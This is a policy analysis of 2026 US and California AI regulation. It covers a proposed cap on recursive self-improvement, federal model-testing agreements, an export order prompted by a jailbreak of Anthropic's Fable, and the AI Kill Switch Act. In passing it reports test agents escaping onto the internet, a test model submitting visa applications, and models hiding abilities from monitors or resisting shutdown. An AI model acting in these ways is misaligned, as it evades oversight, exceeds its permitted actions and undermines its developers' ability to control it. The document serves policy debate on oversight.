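### A cap on recursive self-improvement

Newsom's office uses the term recursive self-improvement only for AI that designs its successor "without human input". It warns that companies are trying to use AI to create new models in a self-sustaining loop, and that this loop could make dangerous incidents more frequent and leave people unable to see or control how AI develops.

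SB 53 does not limit automated AI research, though the summaries of internal risks it requires could cover such work. The new plan combines more transparency about this research with a power to cap its most dangerous forms.

Bullock describes the proposal as a ban, while Newsom's office calls it a power to cap. A ban would apply as soon as the law took effect, but with a power to cap, companies could continue until an official decided to act. Waiting would let the state first find out what companies are doing, but the official would have to recognize the danger in time and be willing to stop a very valuable project.

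A cap must apply to something measurable. For example, the state could limit the computing power that AI agents use for research without human approval, or require an outside assessment before an AI-designed model starts designing another. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but a company that found a more efficient method could stay under it.

The phrase "without human input" could create a large loophole. If an AI model designed its successor and an engineer approved the design in five minutes without understanding it, the company could say that a human had taken part. If the law instead covered any substantial use of AI in designing models, it could restrict ordinary coding assistants. Legislators would need to define the human's role, such as understanding the main changes and having the authority to reject them.

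AVERI agrees with the agency that the first priority of verification organizations should be to monitor steps toward recursive self-improvement. This seems sensible because the state would have trouble setting or enforcing a cap without people who could see a company's internal research.

### Reactions

Newsom's office published its collection of reactions the day after the report, and they were favorable, as one would expect. Jay Shooster, executive director of Citizen Safe AI, said Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if the recommendations became law. Several of the other supporters had long worked for such rules, so their approval is weak evidence of wider support. Bullock's comments are more informative because he explained what he had expected to dislike and which questions remained open.

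Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, called the report a detailed roadmap for independent oversight. He expected disagreements over logistics, timing, costs, and the powers of the states and the federal government.

The experts who advised the agency criticized the industry more harshly. Nelson accused large technology companies of a cavalier attitude toward risk. Reich said that a frontier AI developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models, according to Newsroom America.

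The collection includes no statement from an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic had already called for mandatory safety rules, so they may accept much of the plan but prefer that Congress enact it. Other companies have more reason to resist. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's auditing laws even though they left audits voluntary, and the agency now wants to require independent assessments.

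### Becerra's pledge and the path to legislation

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, fellow Democrat Xavier Becerra, will have a large say in what happens to the recommendations. On 18 September, during the campaign, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had called for that day.

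After winning the election, Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly with the Legislature from January. AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety," he said. He pledged to write robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, so it has less support from him than the other main proposals. He has not ruled it out, however, because he said he would go further where the evidence called for it.

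Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name them, but *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) identifies two senators with relevant proposals. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pacing of AI development, where the cap could fit well, but he announced it in October, before the agency published its report.

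The new Legislature takes office on 7 December. Both houses would have to pass each bill before it reached the governor. An ordinary bill that became law in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

Newsom would prefer a special session, which AVERI also recommends. A governor can call one on a particular subject, and laws passed in it normally take effect about three months after it ends, or immediately with the same two-thirds vote. Given how little time Newsom has left in office, Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely to call one, if he decides it is necessary.

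Newsom planned to issue another executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies could begin administrative work on laws he expected to pass within months. When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he was annoyed and replied that he was doing his job by leading his own. The order could save time, especially in preparing the state to designate verification organizations. But it could not make companies follow rules the Legislature had not passed, and Becerra could withdraw it after taking office.

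## What Washington asks of AI companies

Newsom justifies his recommendations partly by claiming that Washington leaves AI companies to police themselves. That is mostly true of federal law, since no statute requires a company to have a frontier model tested before release. But federal officials test some models in advance, and in June 2026 they made Anthropic take two models offline within hours.

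### Biden's reporting rules and the testing agreements

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained the largest AI models to tell the federal government about that work and share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The main threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations used in training, the number California later used in SB 53. Companies did not need permission to release a model, even if its test results were bad.

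Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He also told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to American leadership in AI, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Nothing has replaced the order's reporting requirement.

That left voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to such testing in August 2024, under Biden. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

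The center can evaluate models both before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give it versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. This makes the tests much more informative, because when an ordinary model refuses to write a program that breaks into a computer, testers can't easily tell whether it can't write one or has only learned to decline.

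This is real outside scrutiny, and California has no equivalent in force. But a company can decline to sign an agreement, and the center cannot block a release. The center also has no statute of its own. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a House draft from June 2026 that would formally authorize the center and give it $100 million a year. The draft would not let any federal agency veto a model's release.

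### The June 2026 order on voluntary reviews

By the spring of 2026, AI's hacking abilities had become a national security concern. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes AI that can find unknown software flaws, write programs to exploit them and run complex cyber operations with very little human input. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

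The main change was the length of the government's review. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump settled on 30 days.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes how a review would work:

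1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

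All of this is voluntary. A developer doesn't have to ask whether its model is covered, and the order gives officials no way to extend the 30 days if they find something alarming. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall outside the review.

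Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those criminal laws bind everyone, but the main computer-crime statute is mostly about intentional break-ins, so it fits a hacker much better than a company whose AI agents escaped from a test.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was its most advanced model, and Fable was a limited version released widely that week. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)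 called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but outsiders could not check its account against the government's because, as Just Security pointed out, officials had published neither the order nor the reasons for it. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

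According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

It is much less clear that the law covers a model running on a company's own servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the department's authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed more doubt. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, but only if someone "releases" the technology to that person. A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model. The department could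 perhaps have treated the answers as the export, but its letter imposed the license requirement on the models.

Even if the department was right about the law, an export order is an awkward way to stop a dangerous model. The directive worked as a shutdown order only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. A company that checked every customer's citizenship could have kept serving Americans, and its American employees could have kept running the model internally. For the same reason, an export order would have done little about the Hugging Face attack.

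The directive nevertheless gave companies more reason to agree to voluntary requests. Gao reports that later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved the partners one by one. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried the government.

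### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Trump had given agencies 60 days to design the review process. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

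The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to go through the framework. Gao reports that only the companies at the meeting would get the details. Some of those companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them, so the framework may not have been as finished as the White House said.

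Two people who attended said the government would not, for now, test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange exception for a security program, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. So outsiders could not tell which companies had joined, what results would worry officials, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

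In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that it was in substance a system of "soft compliance". She said that once the White House decided a model threatened national security, the company would have no room to refuse.

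### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and then announced an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, lists six companies that joined: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI.

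The accord is voluntary. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump presented it as a way for the industry to, in effect, police itself. Trump and Newsom agree that the accord relies on voluntary self-policing, but disagree about whether that is a problem.

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

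The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, when California's Legislature may already be considering bills based on Newsom's recommendations. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: hacking and attacks on critical infrastructure; biological threats and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The last could cover the loss-of-control incidents that worry Newsom and that the June order left out.

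So far, though, the task force has only asked for a report. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding.

The task force wants companies to report incidents. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned the industry that they would not tolerate late notification, although they had no reporting law to enforce. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among them, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

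SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. If Michael's system included a published standard with a short deadline for reporting catastrophic risks, a developer might be able to follow it instead of California's. California would find it hard to accept a confidential arrangement, because companies and the public could not see what standard had replaced the state's.

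Nguyen expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organization that would set safety standards. Clayton oversaw such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises stockbrokers, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. But federal law requires most brokers to join that authority and gives the commission power over its rules. An AI organization would have neither compulsory membership nor federal control over its rules unless Congress acted, so a company that disliked a standard could leave.

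### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, two members of the House introduced a bill to create a clear legal power to shut down AI models. The sponsors were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

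Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large developers would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. If the secretary of homeland security determined that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Four kinds of incident would count:

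- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended behavior by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

These triggers are much broader than California's current definition of a critical safety incident, and several require no injury. The penalties are also much higher, up to $20 million a day for a company that defied an order. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order.

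But the bill has a serious gap. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors say the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in a test. The government could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they escaped onto the internet. That reading seems reasonable, but OpenAI would have a decent argument against it.

The bill might also fail to cover unreleased models. It covers a company that offers the AI system to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from "such technology". An experimental model has no customers and earns nothing, so a developer could claim that the bill does not apply to it. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal models and any incident that spreads beyond the test environment.

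The bill would do little to stop California from passing its own version. It has no general clause overriding state safety laws, only one exempting companies' confidential submissions from state public-records requests. A conflict could still arise if, for instance, Homeland Security chose only to slow a model down because hospitals depended on it, while California ordered the same model shut off.

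Congress left for its autumn recess without passing this bill or any other shutdown law, partly because the sponsors had introduced this one only that summer. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly.

Lawmakers also had not agreed on an approach. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, six House members from both parties proposed a different one that would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In March, the White House had urged Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. The Kill Switch Act would technically comply because it uses an existing department, but it would give that department broad power to write AI rules.

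The companies also disagreed. According to Gao, OpenAI wanted national rules to replace state ones, while Anthropic opposed overriding state safety laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early limits on models themselves. These disagreements probably slowed Congress, though it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

### The administration's defense and its critics

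The administration's main argument is about speed. In the June order, Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and said he wanted the best and most secure technology deployed rapidly. A voluntary program is also quick to set up and change. CAISI was already testing models in 2026, while California was still writing the criteria for its verification organizations.

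Competition with China makes delay look more harmful, because Chinese developers could catch up if American companies had to wait months for approval. The wait would also delay AI tools that could protect American hospitals and utilities against hackers. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether any industry standards would weaken the American position.

There is also a good case for keeping some of the testing secret. A public list of test tasks could show hackers which attacks a model can carry out. The United States withholds some of what it knows about weaknesses in its power grid for much the same reason. Developers could also train their models to score well on the published tasks.

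The White House could publish the names of the participating companies, the deadlines and the consequences of a bad result without revealing the test questions. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria for evaluating models and its basis for restricting Anthropic's. According to Gao, the senators wanted clear rules instead of changing instructions from the White House, and called for legislation.

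Some critics think the administration is too heavy-handed. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, says the June directive amounts to the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process than the voluntary framework. Trump had said only that the June order did not authorize such a regime, which left other laws available. But the complaint about process is fair. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with transparent and fair procedures.

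The directive also weakens the argument about speed. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks, with no warning and no public explanation. Companies can plan for a 30-day review that applies to everyone, unlike a letter that arrives on a Friday evening. The administration already considers a voluntary 30-day review compatible with beating China, so making it compulsory would probably add little burden for the companies that already take part.

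Nguyen thinks that self-regulation can work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety, choose what to measure and decide who judges the results. He wants national security experts, civil society groups and companies that use AI to help set the standards.

### How much of Newsom's claim holds

| Measure | Who takes part | Can a company refuse? | What officials examine | What the public can see | Can officials delay or stop a model? |
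|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duties, until January 2025 | Developers of the largest models | No | Companies' own test results | The rules | No |
| CAISI agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Abilities and security | The outline of the agreements | No |
| June order and August framework | Not disclosed | Formally, yes | Hacking ability | The order only | Only if the company agrees to wait |
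| Export directive of June 2026 | Anthropic | No | A suspected jailbreak | Mainly Anthropic's account | Yes, for foreign users |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Six companies | Yes | Nothing yet, but incident reports are planned | Broad promises | No |

Newsom is right that companies have no general federal duty to test a frontier model, or report on it, before they release it. He is also right that the federal government has no general power to stop a dangerous model. The export directive shows that it can sometimes find a way to do so, but the legal theory behind the directive is disputed and fits only some emergencies.

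He overstates the case if he means nobody in Washington checks the companies' work. CAISI can examine models without their safeguards, which no California agency can do today. The administration has also shown that it will act against a model it fears, and companies now have to consider that when officials ask for something "voluntary".

His claim is strongest for the danger he emphasized in November, that companies could lose control of their own models. The June order covers hacking ability. A developer that joins the program still decides whether its test environment is secure, how closely to monitor its agents and when to turn them off. None of the federal measures in place by November would have required anyone outside the company to watch a test like OpenAI's in July.

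## The 2025 executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He could not preempt state AI laws by himself, so he gave the Justice and Commerce Departments, two federal commissions and his own advisers tasks meant to weaken those laws or persuade Congress to replace them.

In the text published by the White House, Trump makes three complaints about state AI laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups; some states make companies build ideological bias into their models; and some states regulate beyond their borders. His only example is Colorado's AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination" and which he thought might force models to produce false results. A draft also named California as a state that had restricted AI, but the final version did not, according to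 the trade publication Fierce Network. The omission does not protect California, because officials can act against laws that Trump did not mention.

Trump wants Congress to replace the state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". He does not define this standard, but says it should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. Catastrophic risk, the main subject of SB 53, is not on that list. Until Congress acts, the administration is supposed to "check the most onerous and excessive" state laws.

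### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi had 30 days to create the task force and did so on 9 January 2026, a day early. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline.

The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It can also sue over any law that is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. This lets it challenge a wide range of laws but gives it no new legal arguments. It is supposed to consult four of the president's advisers about which laws to challenge, so the White House can influence the choice.

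Baker Botts points out that the department would have to sue and win an injunction to block a state law, which could take months or years, and that companies would have to keep following the law in the meantime. The task force's first case was the suit against Colorado that the department moved to join in April.

The Justice Department cannot sue over Newsom's recommendations because they are not legally binding. If a governor signed them into law, the department could probably sue before the new duties took effect.

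### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. It was supposed to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with Trump's policy, and also laws that the task force should consider challenging. The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the department to include at least two kinds of law:

- laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs
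- laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution

The second kind is the more serious threat to California. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, and the word "may" lets the department list such a law without first showing that it is unconstitutional, which only a court could decide.

Early predictions about the order's targets focused on states other than California. S&P Global reported that Colorado's AI Act and an Illinois law on biometric data were among the most likely. Representatives Evans and Langworthy wanted to add New York's RAISE Act, which they said made the state a "de facto national regulator". The same complaint would apply to California's SB 53, since a company can't easily run one safety program for California and another for everyone else.

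The evaluation had not appeared by June. A broadband notice that depends on it was still missing at the end of September, so the evaluation probably had not appeared by then either. There seems to have been no official finding that any California law was onerous.

The delay also holds up two other parts of the order, the broadband condition and the proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). But without the list, states have to guess which of their laws are considered onerous, and a cautious legislature might avoid passing anything that could end up on it.

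The list covers only existing laws, so Newsom's proposals could not appear on it unless the Legislature passed them. The order does not require the department to update the list.

### The broadband money

In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program to bring internet service to places that lacked it. The program has about $42 billion. After the first round of state plans, roughly $21 billion was left, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, credited the savings to its preference for the cheapest technology.

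Trump's condition applies to "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks, such as training in computer skills. The NTIA had until 11 March to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

It kept putting off its guidance on these funds:

- In February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that the money would go to the states and not return to the Treasury, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'*.
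- On 6 March, days before the deadline, NTIA head Arielle Roth said the agency needed more time to review comments, as Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reports.
- In June, Roth told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come out "this summer".
- On 3 September, the NTIA announced another round of network building and left other uses of the money to later guidance. It said the next day that this guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.
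- On 30 September, states were still waiting, as Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reported.

No state could have lost money under the AI condition by then, because the notice meant to impose it did not exist. But no state had received its non-deployment money either, so the administration could still use all of it as leverage.

California's total broadband allocation is about $1.86 billion, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution T-17920* (2026). The state's approved plan awards $1,415,047,585 of that to projects that would connect about 269,000 homes, businesses and other locations. That leaves about $445 million, the most California could lose under this condition. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because administrative costs and any new construction would come out of the same allocation. Losing the full amount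 would be serious for the state's broadband programs but minor for a state that spends more than $300 billion a year.

California's acceptance of the construction money shows how it might respond to such a condition. In November 2026 it became the last state to take its share. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reports that the federal terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all websites and apps equally, and rules that affect broadband prices. The administration had updated those terms shortly before Trump signed the AI order. But California also sent the Commerce Department a letter calling the terms vague and denying that they overrode state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

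California could sign the construction grant and dispute the terms afterwards, but if the AI condition made the state ineligible for non-deployment money, it would have no grant to sign. It would have to sue for the money or give it up.

The leading case on whether the condition is legal is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told states to set a drinking age of 21 or lose a small share of their highway money. The Supreme Court upheld this partly because the drinking age was related to safe travel, one of the main purposes of highway spending. Trump seems to have anticipated a similar test, since the NTIA's notice must explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens the new broadband networks and the AI services that depend on them.

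That connection looks weak for SB 53. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework has little effect on whether a rural home gets a fiber connection. California could also argue that the NTIA has no authority to impose the condition, because the president ordered it four years after Congress created the program, whereas in *Dole* Congress had written the condition into a statute.

### Other federal grants

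Trump also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, in which officials have some choice about who gets the money. Agencies must decide whether they can give these grants to a state on the condition that it not enact an AI law that conflicts with the order. A state that already has such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the grant.

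This could affect far more money than the broadband condition. It also covers any AI law that conflicts with Trump's policy, including one the task force has challenged, whether or not the law is on the Commerce Department's list. A state could therefore have to choose between a grant and its law before any judge had ruled on the law.

The grant condition is the only funding threat in the order aimed at laws that states have not yet passed. If the Legislature sent Becerra a bill in 2027 that allowed emergency shutdown orders, a federal agency could warn him that signing it would cost the state a research grant. But the statute behind the grant would have to authorize that condition, which would face much the same legal objections as the broadband condition. The order sets no deadline for the grant reviews.

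### The Federal Communications Commission

Once the Commerce Department publishes its list, the FCC has 90 days to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Any such standard would probably be challenged in court.

The provision on an FCC reporting standard is the part of the order most directly aimed at laws like SB 53. How much the standard weakened those laws would depend on whether the FCC meant it as a minimum or a maximum. California's requirement to publish a report with each new model would probably survive a federal requirement to report at least once a year, but it might not survive a federal rule meant to limit paperwork to one report a year.

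The FCC still has no clear authority over AI developers, and its record on overriding state law is mixed even in its own area. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* describes how an appeals court in 2016 overturned the commission's attempt to preempt laws in North Carolina and Tennessee that restricted city-run broadband networks. Those laws concerned communications networks, which are much closer to the commission's usual work than a report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

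An FCC standard might also help companies without preempting California law, if it qualified as a substitute for SB 53's incident-reporting rules. But a "minimally burdensome" standard might well be too weak to qualify.

### The FTC's theory about accuracy

Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until 11 March to explain when the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The commission issued a proposal on 1 July, almost four months late.

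Suppose a company sells employers a tool that predicts which job applicants will do well. The tool gives lower scores to one ethnic group, and the company adjusts them because Colorado could hold it liable for discrimination. The FTC's argument would go roughly like this:

1. Customers generally expect accurate predictions from an AI tool.
2. A company deceives its customers if it quietly adjusts the predictions for some other purpose while still advertising the tool as accurate.
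3. Section 5 has no exception for a company that does this to comply with state law.
4. Colorado is therefore pushing the company to violate federal law, so federal law preempts Colorado's.

The FTC Act has no clause that expressly preempts state laws. In its announcement, the FTC instead calls a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, but according to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC thinks the new version still exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

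The argument is weakest at the second step, because the adjustment is deceptive only if the company keeps it secret. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the proposal would have the FTC pursue companies that distort outputs toward undisclosed objectives. A company that told employers about the adjustment would probably not be deceiving them, so it could obey both Colorado's law and the FTC. The adjustment might also make the tool more accurate, if the low scores came from biased hiring records in the training data.

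Critics also say that the FTC lacks the power to do this. EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made that objection and argued that the commission had not shown how following a state law deceives anyone. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so. EFF also thinks the proposal violates the First Amendment by having the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Trump's order also invokes the First Amendment, but against state disclosure laws.

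Another problem is that, as Steptoe notes, the FTC presented the proposal as guidance rather than a rule, so a judge could find its reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. The guidance could still affect companies, since a developer might stop adjusting its models for fear of an FTC investigation, even if it expected to eventually win in court.

The public had until 31 July to comment, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

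### The legislative framework of March 2026

Finally, Trump told his advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but he set no deadline. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' purchase and use of AI. He also left room for other exceptions.

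These exceptions apply only to the proposal to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. None of the named exceptions covers catastrophic risk or frontier models.

The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. It wanted Congress to protect children who use AI, keep data centers from raising households' electricity bills, and preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. General state laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection would remain in place.

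The most important recommendation for California is that states should not regulate AI development. The White House argued that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposed punishing developers when someone else uses their model to break the law.

If Congress enacted this, California could probably not require independent testing during training or cap recursive self-improvement, since both directly regulate development. It would also likely lose many of SB 53's duties. A shutdown order that stopped a training run would regulate development, but the state could argue that an order to cut off customers regulates only the use of a finished model.

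The White House has a reasonable argument for a national rule on AI development. A model trained in one state usually serves customers in all of them, so one state's training rules can affect the whole country. Congress would still have to decide how strict the national rule should be. Since the White House also opposed a new federal AI regulator, a law based on its framework could remove California's testing rules without replacing them with federal ones. Such a law would set a very low limit on state regulation, rather than the federal minimum standard Newsom asked for.

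### What the order could do to the November proposals

| Instrument | Wider incident reports and other disclosure duties | Testing, safety standards, shutdown orders and the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Could sue once they become law | Could sue once they become law |
| Commerce list | Could include them if the department thinks they may violate the Constitution | Could include them as "onerous" |
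| Broadband condition | Only if the law is on the Commerce list | Only if the law is on the Commerce list |
| Conditions on other grants | Yes, if the grant's statute allows it | Yes, if the grant's statute allows it |
| FCC standard | Yes, if the FCC has the authority | Mostly no |
| FTC statement | No | Mostly no |
| Act of Congress based on the framework | Yes | Yes, though some shutdown orders might survive |

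The disclosure duties are the most exposed, since Trump singled them out twice, for the Commerce list and for the FCC. The Legislature could reduce the risk by having companies send sensitive reports to the state in confidence, as SB 53 already does with incident reports. Being forced to speak to the public is usually a stronger basis for a First Amendment complaint than being forced to give information to the state.

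Independent testing is a partial exception in the FCC's row. If California made companies publish their test results, the FCC could treat that requirement as a disclosure rule, but it could not use a disclosure standard to stop the tests themselves.

The FTC's theory depends on deception, so it has little to do with a shutdown order or a cap on self-improvement, neither of which changes the answers a model gives its users. The theory might come closer to applying if California adopted a safety standard requiring models to refuse requests for instructions to make a pathogen. The instructions might be accurate, so a company could complain that the state was suppressing a truthful answer, but a model that openly refuses a request does not deceive the user.

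The order does not seem to have discouraged many states so far. In June 2026, six months after Trump signed it, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Newsom signed California's two auditing laws in September and asked for much stronger proposals nine days later. He may have had less to fear than his successor will, because neither the Commerce list nor the broadband notice had appeared yet. If they appear in early 2027, Becerra and the Legislature will have to weigh them when deciding which recommendations to pass.

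## The lawsuits over AI laws in Colorado and California

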